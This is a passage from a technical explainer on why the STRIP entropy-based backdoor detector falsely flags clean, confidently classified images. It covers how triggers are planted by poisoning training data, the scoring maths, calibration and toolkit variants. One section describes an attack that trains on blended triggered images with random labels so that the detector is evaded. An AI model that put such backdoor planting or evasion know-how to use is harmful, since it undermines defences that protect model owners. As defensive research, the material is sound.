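# Why entropy-based backdoor detectors fail on clean inputs with low prediction entropy

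## Prediction entropy as a warning sign, and its two kinds of error

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in an image classifier during training. It makes the classifier output a class of the attacker's choosing whenever a certain pattern, the trigger, appears in the picture. Some defences leave the classifier unchanged and screen each input as it arrives. One group of these uses entropy to measure how uncertain the classifier's predictions are, and raises an alarm when the uncertainty is unusually low. These defences assume that strongly disturbing an ordinary input makes the classifier unsure about it, but this is not true of all ordinary inputs.

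*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019), the paper that made the method well known, reports a case of this. Its detector, also named STRIP, screened pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. The detector blends each incoming picture with 100 others and averages the entropy of the classifier's predictions on the blends. Pictures without a trigger averaged 0.97 bits. The detector flags scores below 0.28 bits, a threshold meant to flag about 1% of trigger-free pictures by mistake. The lowest score among the 2,000 trigger-free pictures in the test was 0.029 bits, about a tenth of the threshold. The classifier's predictions stayed nearly certain on blend after blend, so the detector flags a harmless photograph as an attack.

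### What the defender is looking for

A classifier assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. A neural network usually does this by computing a probability vector, which is a list of nonnegative numbers, one per class, that sum to 1. The class with the largest number is the prediction. For CIFAR-10, the vector has ten entries, and an output of 0.90 for cat, 0.06 for dog and 0.04 spread across the other eight classes is a confident prediction of cat.

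An attacker typically plants a backdoor by tampering with the training data. In an example from Gao and colleagues, the attacker takes 600 of the 50,000 images in a training set of handwritten digits, stamps a small square in the bottom right corner of each, and changes their labels to 7. The trained network classifies 98.86% of unstamped digits correctly, but it classifies 99.86% of stamped digits as 7, whatever they are. The square is the trigger, and 7 is the target class, which is the class the backdoor makes the network predict. Inputs that carry the trigger are called triggered inputs, and all others are called clean inputs.

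The backdoored network's accuracy on clean digits is no worse than the 98.62% scored by a network with no backdoor. Attackers need to preserve this accuracy because, as Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019) point out in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, a loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs could make the classifier useless to its owner and also give the attack away. So the usual check on a model from an outside supplier, running it on some test data, does not reveal the backdoor.

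Searching inputs for the trigger itself is not much more promising, because the defender doesn't know what it looks like. It can have any shape, size or position. *MISA* (Kiourti, Li and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the attack with a yellow square that makes the classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit sign, but it also tests Instagram filters applied to the whole image as triggers. The defender in both of these papers has a modest set of clean images and no triggered ones, so they can't train a second classifier to tell the two apart.

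The detector can still use the trigger's effect on predictions. *An Adaptive Black-box Defense against Trojan Attacks (TrojDef)* (Liu, Khreishah and colleagues, 2022) argues that a single prediction on the undisturbed input reveals little, because a stop sign with a trigger and a real speed-limit sign can both produce a confident "speed limit". The detector therefore disturbs the input by blending or adding noise. This damages the features the classifier uses to recognise a clean object, so its predictions should vary. A trigger that works on any image should keep working when the image around it changes, so the predictions should stay stable.

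### Measuring uncertainty in bits

Shannon entropy turns "wavering" and "firm" into a number. For a prediction that gives probability $p_i$ to class $i$ out of $M$ classes, it is

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where a class with zero probability contributes nothing. Take a ten-class classifier. If all the probability sits on one class, the only term is $1 \times \log_2 1$, and the entropy is 0 bits. If two classes get one half each, each contributes $0.5 \times 1$, and the total is 1 bit. If all ten classes get 0.1, the entropy is $\log_2 10$, or 3.32 bits, and no ten-class prediction can exceed that. The ceiling rises with the number of classes. For the 43 kinds of traffic sign in GTSRB, another common test collection, it is 5.43 bits, so a score that is low for one classifier need not be low for another.

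The entropies in the opening case can be compared to splits between two classes. A 60/40 split has an entropy of 0.97 bits, the average for clean pictures. A 95/5 split has 0.29 bits, close to the alarm line, and an entropy of 0.029 bits requires about 99.7% on one class. These comparisons apply to the average over 100 blends, and single blends will have higher or lower entropies. Entropy does not depend on which class holds the probability, so a prediction certain of "cat" and one certain of "truck" both have zero entropy.

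An input's entropy score is the number a detector computes from one or more of these entropies. In STRIP, it is the average entropy over the blends.

### Thresholds and the two errors

The detector flags every input whose entropy score is at or below a threshold and lets the rest through. It can make two kinds of error, flagging a clean input or letting a backdoored one through.

| | Score at or below threshold | Score above threshold |
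|---|---|---|
| Clean input | False alarm | Correctly accepted |
| Triggered input | Correctly flagged | Miss |

Gao and colleagues measure false alarms with the false rejection rate (FRR), the share of clean inputs that the detector flags, and misses with the false acceptance rate (FAR), the share of triggered inputs that it lets through. Other authors, including Kiourti and colleagues, treat "triggered" as the positive finding and report a false positive rate, which equals the FRR, and a true positive rate, which is one minus the FAR.

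Raising the threshold catches more triggered inputs but also flags more clean ones. With the square trigger on handwritten digits, STRIP missed 1.85% of triggered inputs when Gao and colleagues set the threshold for 1% false alarms, and 0.75% when they allowed 3%. Even a 1% false-alarm rate can make most alarms false when triggered inputs are rare. If one input in a thousand is triggered and the detector catches every one, then among 10,000 inputs it will flag the 10 triggered ones and about 100 clean ones, so about ten of every eleven alarms will be false.

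To choose the threshold, the defender runs the detector on a calibration set of inputs they know to be clean and looks at where the scores fall. This is still common practice. *Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models*, a 2026 paper on models that reason in text about images, uses a different score but also fits its threshold only to clean examples, between 20 and 100 of them.

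Such a procedure controls only the false-alarm rate. The defender can set that rate using the scores of clean inputs, but the miss rate depends on the scores of triggered inputs, which the defender has never seen. Gao and colleagues could measure misses only by acting as the attacker in their own experiment. They found that STRIP missed no triggered traffic signs at 1% false alarms. Liu and colleagues later trained their own traffic-sign classifiers and found that STRIP missed every triggered input for all four triggers they tried, also at 1% false alarms. A defender with only clean scores could not have known which of the two situations applied.

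Researchers often use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to judge a score without choosing a threshold. The curve plots the share of triggered inputs caught against the share of clean inputs flagged as the threshold moves. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) describes the area more simply as the probability that a random positive example outscores a random negative one. For an entropy detector, this is the probability that a random triggered input has lower entropy than a random clean one, and so looks more suspicious. A value of 1 means perfect ordering and 0.5 means chance. In *SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023), STRIP's AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.989 against an attack that uses a small patch and 0.475 against one that slightly warps the whole image.

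A high AUROC does not determine how many false alarms a detector will produce in use. In the opening case, every triggered picture scored below 0.00000001 bits, while the most confidently classified clean picture scored 0.029. Every triggered picture therefore scored lower than every clean one, so the AUROC on that sample is 1, and a threshold of 0.01 would have made no errors. But choosing that threshold would have required seeing the triggered scores. The threshold set from clean scores alone was 0.28, so the clean picture that scored 0.029 was falsely flagged.

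### Low entropy and high entropy as alarms

STRIP treats low entropy as a warning sign, but earlier work in machine learning treated high entropy as one. A deployed classifier will eventually receive out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike anything in its training data, such as a street scene sent to a classifier of animals and vehicles. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed to detect these inputs by flagging predictions with low confidence, measured as the probability of the predicted class. This probability tends to be lower for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones that the classifier gets right.

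High entropy also serves as a warning sign. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) includes entropy among the scores it compares, with higher values indicating more uncertainty. *Galaxy Morphology Classification* (2026), on sorting galaxies by shape, uses entropy as a baseline because predictions are often less certain for unfamiliar inputs.

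The two kinds of detector therefore treat a clean photograph recognised with near certainty in opposite ways. A detector of unfamiliar inputs rates it as highly normal, while a backdoor detector flags it as an attack if the certainty survives the disturbance. High confidence can also cause a detector of unfamiliar inputs to miss what it should catch. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and it gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. But the false alarms of a detector of unfamiliar inputs come from clean inputs that are hard or odd. Confident clean inputs directly cause false alarms only when low entropy is the warning sign.

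Backdoor detectors raise false alarms on clean inputs whose scores fall at the suspicious end. With an entropy detector, these are the inputs the classifier is surest about, but detectors that use other scores raise false alarms on other inputs. *SpecGuard* (2026) protects language models when a small draft model proposes text and a larger one accepts or rejects it, and it treats a low acceptance rate as a sign of an active backdoor. Its false alarms come mainly from clean queries with naturally low acceptance rates, most of which have short answers. Some of these answers are hard for the draft model to predict because their entropy is high. *IDEA* (2026), a defence for agents that operate software through its screen, first tests for unusual inputs and can raise an alarm only on steps that the test singles out. At its 1% setting, it flags about one in seven of the unusual clean steps and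 none of the ordinary ones.

### The assumption under test

Entropy-based backdoor detection assumes that clean inputs have higher prediction entropy than triggered ones. In the STRIP paper, Gao and colleagues write that a clean input "always exhibits high entropy" and a triggered one always low. *DLP* (2024) uses the same assumption to clean training data. It computes the entropy of the prediction on each training example and sets aside a fixed fraction with the lowest values as poisoned. It deliberately makes these predictions with a model that has learned the trigger but has not yet learned the real task well, so that predictions on clean examples are uncertain. This precaution is sensible, but it suggests that the assumption is less reliable for a deployed classifier, which should have learned its task. SCALE-UP replaces entropy with a count of how often the predicted label stays the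 same when the detector multiplies all pixel values. Guo and colleagues found that the label stays the same much more often for clean images of some classes than of others, so they adjusted the score for each predicted class.

Gao and colleagues' own measurements contradict the word "always", taken literally. When they made the trigger 80% transparent, the lowest clean score was 0.0040 bits and the highest triggered score was 0.0172, so the two groups overlapped. STRIP still caught every triggered input in that test, with a threshold of about 0.15. A detector can evidently still be useful when a few clean inputs score as low as triggered ones, provided that its owner can tolerate the false alarms.

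The assumption can also fail for triggered inputs. Kiourti and colleagues found triggers, such as patches placed over the main part of the image, whose inputs scored higher than clean ones. A detector misses these inputs even when the clean inputs score as expected. False alarms depend only on the lowest clean scores, because the threshold sits in the lower tail of the clean distribution. Clean pictures averaged 0.97 bits and triggered ones practically zero, but the clean average gives very little information about how many clean inputs are in that tail or what kind they are.

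## How STRIP scores an input

Whether a clean input falls in that lower tail depends on how the detector computes its score. STRIP (strong intentional perturbation) computes the entropy of the classifier's prediction for each blend and averages the results, without comparing the blends with one another. A clean picture can therefore get the lowest possible score if the classifier is fully confident about each blend, even when it assigns every blend a different class.

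### From one picture to one number

The defender needs the classifier's output probabilities, a held-out set of clean images to blend with, and a threshold, which Gao and colleagues call the detection boundary. The scoring uses no correct labels, either for the incoming image or for the held-out ones. When an image $x$ arrives, the detector does the following:

1. It makes $N$ copies of $x$.
2. For each copy, it draws a clean image at random from the held-out set and blends the two.
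3. It runs the classifier on the $N$ blends, which gives $N$ probability vectors.
4. It computes the Shannon entropy of each vector.
5. It averages the $N$ entropies.
6. It flags $x$ if the average is at or below the boundary.

Write $p^{(n)}_i$ for the probability that the classifier gives to class $i$ on the $n$-th blend, with $M$ classes in all. Steps 4 and 5 are then

$$H_n = -\sum_{i=1}^{M} p^{(n)}_i \log_2 p^{(n)}_i, \qquad H = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} H_n$$

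and $H$ is the entropy score. The classifier also runs on the unblended image, because its owner still needs an answer, but that prediction does not enter $H$. The detector doesn't check whether the blends get the same class as the image itself, either.

A blend is a weighted sum of two pictures, pixel by pixel, so that both show through. Gao and colleagues name the software function they used for this but don't give the weights. The weights probably affect the scores, since an incoming picture should be easier to recognise in the blend if it is weighted more heavily.

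Gao and colleagues illustrate this with a handwritten 8, which they blend with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7. The classifier's predictions for the four blends differ widely. When the same 8 carries the square trigger, the classifier predicts 7, the target class, for all four. They then blend clean and triggered versions of three more digits with 1,000 others each. The classifier predicts a mixture of digits for the clean versions and 7 every time for the triggered ones.

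Suppose STRIP makes four blends of a photograph. The classifier splits its probability 60/40 between two classes on the first, 95/5 on the second, evenly between two classes on the third, and evenly among three on the fourth. The entropies are 0.97, 0.29, 1 and 1.58 bits, and the score is their average, 0.96 bits, which is close to the clean average on CIFAR-10. If the photograph carries a trigger and the classifier gives the target class 99.9% probability on all four blends, each entropy is about 0.011 bits, and so is the score.

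### Certain predictions that disagree

The formula only measures how unsure the classifier is on each blend separately. The score can therefore be low even when the blends land in different classes, as the blends of the clean 8 do. Gao and colleagues describe the score as a measure of the randomness of the predicted classes, which would suggest a high score in that case.

Suppose the classifier puts all its probability on cat for one blend, ship for the next, then frog, then truck. Each vector has zero entropy, so the mean is 0 bits and STRIP flags the picture, even though the predicted class changes with every blend. Averaging the four vectors before computing the entropy gives a probability of 1/4 for each of the four classes and an entropy of 2 bits.

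The gap between the two numbers is a known quantity, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far a set of probability vectors differ from their average. If $\bar p$ is the average of the $N$ vectors, then

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} H_n + \mathrm{JSD}, \qquad \mathrm{JSD} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p^{(n)}_i \log_2 \frac{p^{(n)}_i}{\bar p_i}$$

Splitting the logarithm of the fraction into a difference of two logarithms shows this. The terms with $\log_2 p^{(n)}_i$ sum to minus the mean entropy, and the terms with $-\log_2 \bar p_i$ sum to the entropy of $\bar p$. The divergence is zero when all $N$ predictions are identical and is never negative, so the entropy of the average is never below the mean entropy. STRIP's score is the mean entropy, without the divergence.

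| Predictions on four blends | Mean entropy (STRIP's score) | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Entropy of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain, same class each time | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Certain, four different classes | 0 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Evenly split among the same four classes each time | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |

A successful trigger produces the pattern in the top row. STRIP's score can't tell it from the pattern in the middle row.

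This conclusion is an inference from the equations, since Gao and colleagues do not discuss the case. Code written by others gives it limited support. BackdoorMBTI's *Adding New Defenses*, a tutorial for a toolkit of backdoor attacks and defences, uses STRIP as its example and computes a base-2 entropy for each prediction without averaging the predictions first. However, the tutorial simplifies STRIP by adding random noise to images instead of blending them and by leaving out the step that combines the entropies into one score. It also omits the convention that a class with zero probability contributes nothing to the entropy. If the computer rounds a probability down to exactly zero, the entropy is undefined, the comparison with the threshold fails, and the code accepts the input as clean.

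The published scores are more direct evidence that STRIP averages the entropies of separate predictions, rather than taking the entropy of an averaged prediction. In the test with the square trigger, clean handwritten digits averaged 0.196 bits, with a standard deviation of 0.074. If that number were the entropy of an averaged prediction, a typical digit would have at least 97% of the averaged probability on a single class, and nearly all its blends would have been classified as the same digit. That is hard to reconcile with the clean 8, whose blends were classified quite differently. A mean of entropies would be about 0.196 bits if the classifier gave about 97% probability to one class on each blend, even if that class differed between blends.

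So a clean picture can score near zero either because the original object dominates every blend and the classifier predicts the same class each time with high confidence, or because the classifier is just as confident but its prediction changes with the held-out picture. The 100 entropies for the clean CIFAR-10 photograph that scored 0.029 bits add up to 2.9 bits, so at most two of its blends can have had an entropy of 1 bit or more, and at least 71 must have had over 98.7% of the probability on one class. The score doesn't show whether it was the same class each time.

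The entropy of the average prediction would give a high score to clean pictures whose confident answers change between blends, but it would also rise when a trigger sometimes fails. Suppose the classifier is certain of the trigger's target class on 90 blends out of 100 and certain of some other class on the remaining ten. The mean entropy is still 0 bits, so STRIP catches the input. The entropy of the average is at least 0.47 bits, which is above the 0.28-bit boundary from CIFAR-10, though that boundary would also have to move because clean scores would rise too. With either score, a defender who sets the threshold for 1% false alarms should get about 1%. The scores would differ in which clean inputs they flag and how many triggered inputs they miss, but Gao and colleagues did not compare them.

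### Results on digits, photographs and traffic signs

Gao and colleagues tested STRIP on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, scoring 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered inputs in each test with $N = 100$. On MNIST the triggers were the small square, which covers nine pixels, and a heart as large as the whole digit image. On CIFAR-10 they used one small and one large trigger, and on GTSRB they used the same small one. The networks were small even for 2019, with between about 81,000 and 308,000 parameters. Every backdoor sent at least 99.86% of triggered inputs to the target class, and accuracy on clean inputs was at most about one percentage point below that of a network without a backdoor.

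STRIP sets the boundary by fitting a normal curve to the clean scores and taking the percentile that matches the chosen false-alarm rate. For a 1% rate, this is 2.33 standard deviations below the mean. With the small trigger on CIFAR-10, the mean was 0.97 bits and the standard deviation 0.30, so the boundary should be about 0.27 bits; the published value is 0.28. The false-alarm rates in the table below therefore come from the fitted curve. On MNIST, a low enough target rate gives a negative boundary.

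| Data and trigger | Mean clean score (standard deviation) | Boundary and misses at 2% false alarms | At 1% | At 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, square | 0.196 (0.074) | 0.046; 1.1% | 0.026; 1.85% | not reported |
| MNIST, heart | 0.189 (0.071) | 0.055; 0% | 0.0235; 0% | 0.0057; 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10, small | 0.97 (0.30) | 0.36; 0% | 0.28; 0% | 0.20; 0% |
| CIFAR-10, large | 1.11 (0.31) | 0.46; 0% | 0.38; 0% | 0.30; 0% |
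| GTSRB, small | 0.53 (0.19) | 0.133; 0% | 0.081; 0% | 0.034; 0% |

These results are strong, with no misses on photographs or traffic signs, but slightly weaker than Gao and colleagues describe. Their table lists a 1.85% miss rate for the square on MNIST, although they write that a 1% false-alarm rate always kept misses under 1% in these tests. The 0.46% miss rate they give when comparing STRIP with other detectors is an average.

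The boundary for 1% false alarms ranges from 0.0235 bits on MNIST to 0.38 on CIFAR-10. It also varies among classifiers trained for the same task. When Gao and colleagues trained five more CIFAR-10 classifiers with the small trigger at different levels of transparency, the boundary for 0.5% false alarms ranged from 0.10 to 0.22 bits. A defender therefore can't reuse another classifier's boundary and has to measure clean scores on the classifier in use. Gao and colleagues see this as an advantage over an earlier method, Neural Cleanse, whose single cut-off for all models has to come from reference models that the defender trains.

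Most of the misses on MNIST seem to come from the digit classifier in the table, which has only two convolutional layers. When Gao and colleagues replaced it with an eight-layer network, misses for the square trigger fell from 1.85% to zero at 1% false alarms, and were 0.03% at 0.5% false alarms. On CIFAR-10, they replaced the eight-layer network with a shallow one, which had about 70% accuracy on clean photographs and missed 0.6% of triggered inputs at 1% false alarms. The eight-layer network missed none. They suggest that a larger network memorises the trigger more strongly, so blending disturbs its effect less. They also expect a larger network to be more sensitive to blending on clean inputs, which would mean fewer low clean scores. The miss rates fit the first suggestion but don't test the second, because Gao and colleagues fixed the false-alarm rate in advance.

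Of ten triggered photographs that got past the detector on the shallow network, the classifier assigned only four to the target class, horse. The trigger had no effect on the other six, and three of those got their correct labels. These six count as misses in the table although they don't help the attacker, so the miss rate somewhat overstates the danger when a trigger is this unreliable.

Gao and colleagues also tested other triggers on CIFAR-10. With ten triggers in one classifier, each sending inputs to a different class, the worst result was 0.1% misses at 0.5% false alarms. When the trigger was a semi-transparent Hello Kitty picture laid over the entire image, the lowest clean score was 0.0035 bits and the highest triggered score was 0.0024. They report 0% errors of both kinds for this trigger, which requires a boundary inside a gap of about a thousandth of a bit.

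### How many blends are enough

STRIP draws the held-out images at random, so the same input would get a slightly different score if the detector ran again. More blends reduce this noise but take more computation. Gao and colleagues recommend choosing $N$ with only clean inputs. The defender raises $N$ step by step, computes the standard deviation of the clean scores each time, and stops when the standard deviation barely changes.

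A short calculation shows why the standard deviation levels off. Let $\mu_x$ be the score that picture $x$ would get with an unlimited number of blends, and $\sigma_x^2$ the variance of the entropy from one blend of $x$ to the next. If the detector draws the blends independently, the variance of scores across clean pictures is

$$\operatorname{Var}(H) = \operatorname{Var}(\mu_x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma_x^2]}{N}$$

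The last term is the noise from the random draw and shrinks as $N$ grows. The remaining variation is the real difference between pictures. If the entropies of a picture's blends had a standard deviation of 0.6 bits, for example, the standard deviation of its score across runs would be about 0.19 bits at $N = 10$ and 0.06 at $N = 100$. When $N$ is small, a clean picture whose $\mu_x$is a little above the boundary can score below it by chance. More blends make this less likely, but they will not help a clean picture whose $\mu_x$ is itself below the boundary.

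Gao and colleagues varied $N$ from 2 to 100 on traffic signs, using a 20-layer network and the small trigger. By around $N = 10$, the highest triggered score was below the lowest clean score, and the standard deviation of the clean scores had settled. This test covered only one dataset and one trigger, and the clean and triggered scores were far apart to begin with. On MNIST, where the two groups overlap, extra noise in the scores would probably cause more errors.

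At $N = 10$, STRIP took 6.125 milliseconds per input on a free Google graphics processor, with 0.1 milliseconds spent making the blends and 6.025 classifying them. This was 1.32 times the 4.63 milliseconds needed for an ordinary prediction on a single image. Classifying ten blends took only a little longer than classifying one image because the processor handles them in a batch. If the detector and the ordinary prediction ran one after the other, the owner would wait about 10.8 milliseconds for a screened answer. Gao and colleagues note that the blends are independent, so several copies of the classifier could process them in parallel.

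### STRIP as a baseline

Researchers today mostly use STRIP as a baseline for new detectors. Several toolkits include it, and their versions differ from the original and from each other. Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.defences.transformer.poisoning* uses 20 blends by default, and TrojanZoo's *input_filtering* uses 64, with a blend weight of 0.5 and a false-positive rate of 5%. In the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, the 1% target error rate is labelled the false acceptance rate, but a threshold set from clean scores can only fix the false rejection rate.

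BackdoorBench's *detection_infer.strip* departs further from the paper. It uses the smallest and largest entropies among the clean samples as its thresholds, without fitting a curve. The original algorithm has no upper threshold, since it treats high entropy as a sign that the input is clean. Two papers that report results for "STRIP" may therefore have used different numbers of blends and different threshold rules, and a difference in their miss rates could come from these choices rather than from the attacks.

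BackdoorMBTI's *Defenses* lists STRIP for images, text and audio, and as a way to produce a clean dataset, which is different from screening inputs as they arrive. *RPP* (2026) uses it to look for triggered examples in datasets whose classes differ in size. On balanced data, in the first of ten tests, STRIP flagged 98.5% of the triggered examples and 10.3% of the clean ones. At the strongest imbalance, it flagged 18.6% of the triggered examples.

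In *STEP*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use STRIP as a baseline for their own detector of backdoors in speech models. They credit STRIP with working on a deployed model without retraining it or accessing its internals. They object that it needs output probabilities, which many commercial services do not return, and that it assumes a trigger that works on any input. STEP needs only the predicted label. One of its two branches superimposes other material on the recording, much as STRIP blends images, and records whether the label changes. The other applies milder distortions that leave the content intact, because some triggers stop working under changes that do not alter the predicted label of an ordinary recording.

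A detector that counts label changes registers the disagreement among the four certain blends, which STRIP's mean entropy leaves out. But the count ignores how confident each prediction is, so a clean input that keeps one label at 40% probability on every blend looks as stable as one that keeps it at 99.9%. STRIP gives the 40% input a score of at least 1.3 bits, far above any boundary in Gao and colleagues' tests.

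## Why some clean inputs have low entropy

A clean input gets a low entropy score when the classifier is nearly certain about most of the input's blends. This is more likely if the classifier's probabilities are too extreme, if the input has features strong enough to survive blending, if there are few classes, or if one class dominates the training data. Experiments support some of these causes directly, while others follow mainly from the formula for the score.

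### Overconfident networks

The last layer of a neural classifier produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_M$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{z_j}}$$

The prediction entropy depends only on the differences between logits. Suppose a classifier has ten classes and the winning logit is 4 above the other nine, which are equal. The winning class gets 86% of the probability, and the entropy is 1.04 bits. If the lead doubles to 8, the winning class gets 99.7% and the entropy falls to 0.04 bits. The predicted class is the same both times, so the classifier is no more accurate in the second case. But if all the blends of a clean CIFAR-10 photograph had a lead of 8, STRIP would flag it, because 0.04 is well below the boundary of 0.28 bits. The entropy falls below that boundary at a lead of about 5.7.

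Training tends to widen the lead. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. This loss falls from 0.15 at a lead of 4 to 0.003 at a lead of 8, so a network can keep lowering it by enlarging the logits on examples it already classifies correctly. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes a similar process as the usual explanation for overconfidence, in which large models can memorise their training data and push their confidence up. It adds that size can't be the full explanation, because logistic regression, a much simpler method, is overconfident even with plenty of data and few parameters.

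A classifier is overconfident if its confidence exceeds its accuracy, for example if it is right only 85% of the time when it assigns its chosen class a probability of 95%. It is well calibrated if the two match. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) reports in its survey of past work that deep networks are substantially more overconfident than earlier architectures, although vision transformers, a newer design, tend to be better calibrated than convolutional networks on familiar kinds of image.

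More recent networks can be underconfident. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three older image classifiers with three newer ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, and found that the newer ones were underconfident. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time, and its confidence and accuracy differed by 9.4 percentage points on average, so its average confidence was probably about 77%. They then damaged the images with 19 kinds of corruption, such as fog, blur and pixelation, at five strengths. The older networks became more overconfident as the damage increased, while the newer ones moved only slightly in that direction and ConvNeXt stayed underconfident.

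Blending is also a kind of damage, so these results suggest that older networks are more prone to low clean scores. The evidence is indirect, though, because Hekler and colleagues did not test blends, and they measured confidence relative to accuracy, whereas entropy depends on confidence alone. If damage lowers a network's accuracy from 90% to 50% and its average confidence from 95% to 75%, the network becomes much more overconfident, but the entropy of its predictions rises.

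An owner also can't count on a newer architecture to prevent the problem. When Hekler and colleagues adapted ConvNeXt and BEiT to medical images, they found the usual pattern of larger calibration errors where classification errors were larger. They attribute the models' good calibration on ImageNet to extensive pretraining on similar pictures.

Recalibrating a classifier also changes its entropy scores. Temperature scaling, the standard method, divides all logits by a constant chosen on held-out data. Dividing by 2 reduces a lead of 8 to 4, which raises the entropy in the ten-class example from 0.04 to 1.04 bits. An underconfident network needs a constant below 1, which lowers entropy. Hekler and colleagues recommend this correction for ConvNeXt, where it cut the calibration error from 0.094 to 0.016. If an owner applied it after setting STRIP's boundary, the same clean images would cause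 more false alarms.

The review of calibration metrics mentions another proposed cause of overconfidence, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which most modern networks use. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its logits can keep growing as an input moves in a straight line away from the training data, and one class's lead over the others grows with them. It is unclear how far this applies to STRIP. If the two blending weights add up to 1, every pixel of the blend lies between the corresponding pixels of two ordinary pictures, so the blend is unusual but not far from the training data in this sense. Weights that add up to more than 1 would move it further away.

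#### Depth and training on blends

Tests by STRIP's developers show that the entropy of clean inputs depends on the network. *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (Gao, Kim and colleagues, 2019) extends STRIP to text and audio under the name STRIP-ViTA and reports new image tests with networks of 20 and 44 layers. On traffic signs, the entropy threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate was 0.083 bits with the 20-layer network and 0.034 with the 44-layer one, though both classified about 96% of clean signs correctly. On CIFAR-10, the threshold fell from 0.25 to 0.21 bits. The tests used only one network of each size per dataset, so the differences could be partly chance. But 5% of clean signs scored at or below 0.067 bits on the 44-layer network, so the 20-layer network's threshold would have flagged more than 5% of them instead of 1%.

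The other result comes from an attack that Gao and colleagues devised against their original detector. They took 600 pictures with a trigger, blended each with ten others, gave every blend a random label, and added the blends to the training set. The resulting CIFAR-10 network still classified 86.6% of clean photographs correctly, but their scores were always above 3.0 bits, close to the ten-class maximum of 3.32. With the same trigger and ordinary training, the average had been 1.11. Training had evidently made the network's predictions uncertain for blends in general. So the certainty of a network's predictions on blended pictures depends heavily on whether its training set included such pictures, and it can change greatly while accuracy on ordinary pictures barely changes.

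### Features that survive blending

Even on one network, entropy scores vary between clean pictures. A plausible reason is that some objects have a bold shape or distinctive colour that remains recognisable when another picture, the overlay, is blended with them. How recognisable these features remain should depend on the overlay's contents and on the blending weight, which is the incoming picture's share of the blend.

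A simple model shows the effect. Suppose each picture provides a certain amount of evidence for its own class and none for the others, and the classifier's logit for a class is the evidence for it multiplied by the picture's weight. Real networks do not add up evidence this neatly, but the direction of the effects should be similar. With ten classes, the entropy of a single blend is as follows:

| Weight of incoming picture | Its evidence | Overlay's evidence | Nonzero logits | Entropy |
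|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 10, for another class | 5 and 5 | 1.23 bits |
| 0.7 | 10 | 10, for another class | 7 and 3 | 0.21 bits |
| 0.5 | 20 | 10, for another class | 10 and 5 | 0.06 bits |
| 0.5 | 10 | 10, for the same class | 10 | 0.006 bits |

Raising the weight from 0.5 to 0.7 brings this blend below the CIFAR-10 boundary. Doubling the evidence in the picture does the same at the original weight, and an overlay of the same class gives the lowest entropy because both pictures are evidence for that class. A lower weight would therefore raise the entropy of clean inputs, but it would also fade the trigger in a triggered picture. Gao and colleagues did not vary the weight, so their results can't show which weight is the best compromise. The effect of bold features is also an inference.

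The effect of the overlay's class, however, has experimental support. STRIP-ViTA's tests include a network that classifies IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. Text can't be blended like pictures, so the detector replaces 70% of the words in the incoming review with the most characteristic words from a held-out review. Gao and colleagues initially drew the held-out reviews from both classes, so about half would share the incoming review's class and tend to confirm the prediction. In a second version, the detector first classifies the incoming review and then takes words only from reviews of the opposite class.

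| False-alarm rate | Boundary, words from both classes | Boundary, opposite class only | Misses, both classes | Misses, opposite class only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.196 | 0.317 | 6.5% | 0.65% |
| 3% | 0.180 | 0.293 | 10.3% | 2.05% |
| 1% | 0.137 | 0.255 | 24.0% | 7.1% |
| 0.5% | 0.119 | 0.215 | 32.6% | 19.9% |

The change raised the boundaries, which mark the low end of the clean scores, by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.9. If half of the held-out reviews came from the same class as the input, and their words left the classifier completely certain, removing those reviews should roughly double the scores. The measured increase is a little smaller, which fits the idea that same-class reviews contribute much less entropy than others.

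Some clean reviews still had low entropy when the replacement words came from the opposite class, probably because decisive words survived the replacement. The detector replaces 70 of the 100 words the network reads. If it picks them at random and a review contains five words that each reveal its sentiment, there is an 84% chance that at least one survives.

Same-class overlays should matter less when there are more classes, since only about one overlay in ten shares the input's class in a balanced ten-class set. The image tests in STRIP-ViTA support this. For the 20-layer networks, Gao and colleagues overlaid traffic signs on CIFAR-10 photographs, and CIFAR-10 photographs on traffic signs, so no overlay belonged to any of the classifier's classes. The traffic-sign boundary for 1% false alarms was 0.083 bits, compared with 0.081 in the original paper, where the overlays were other traffic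 signs. The lowest clean score on CIFAR-10 was 0.010 bits, compared with 0.029 in the original test. The comparison isn't exact, because the triggers and the CIFAR-10 networks differed between the two papers, but clean scores can clearly be very low even when no overlay shares the input's class.

### Few classes

Entropy can't exceed the logarithm of the number of classes, so a two-class review classifier can't score above 1 bit on any input. The number of classes also affects scores far below this maximum. With the same lead in logits, a prediction has less entropy if the winning class has fewer rivals to share the remaining probability:

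| Lead of the winning logit | 2 classes | 10 classes | 43 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.13 bits | 1.04 bits | 3.33 bits |
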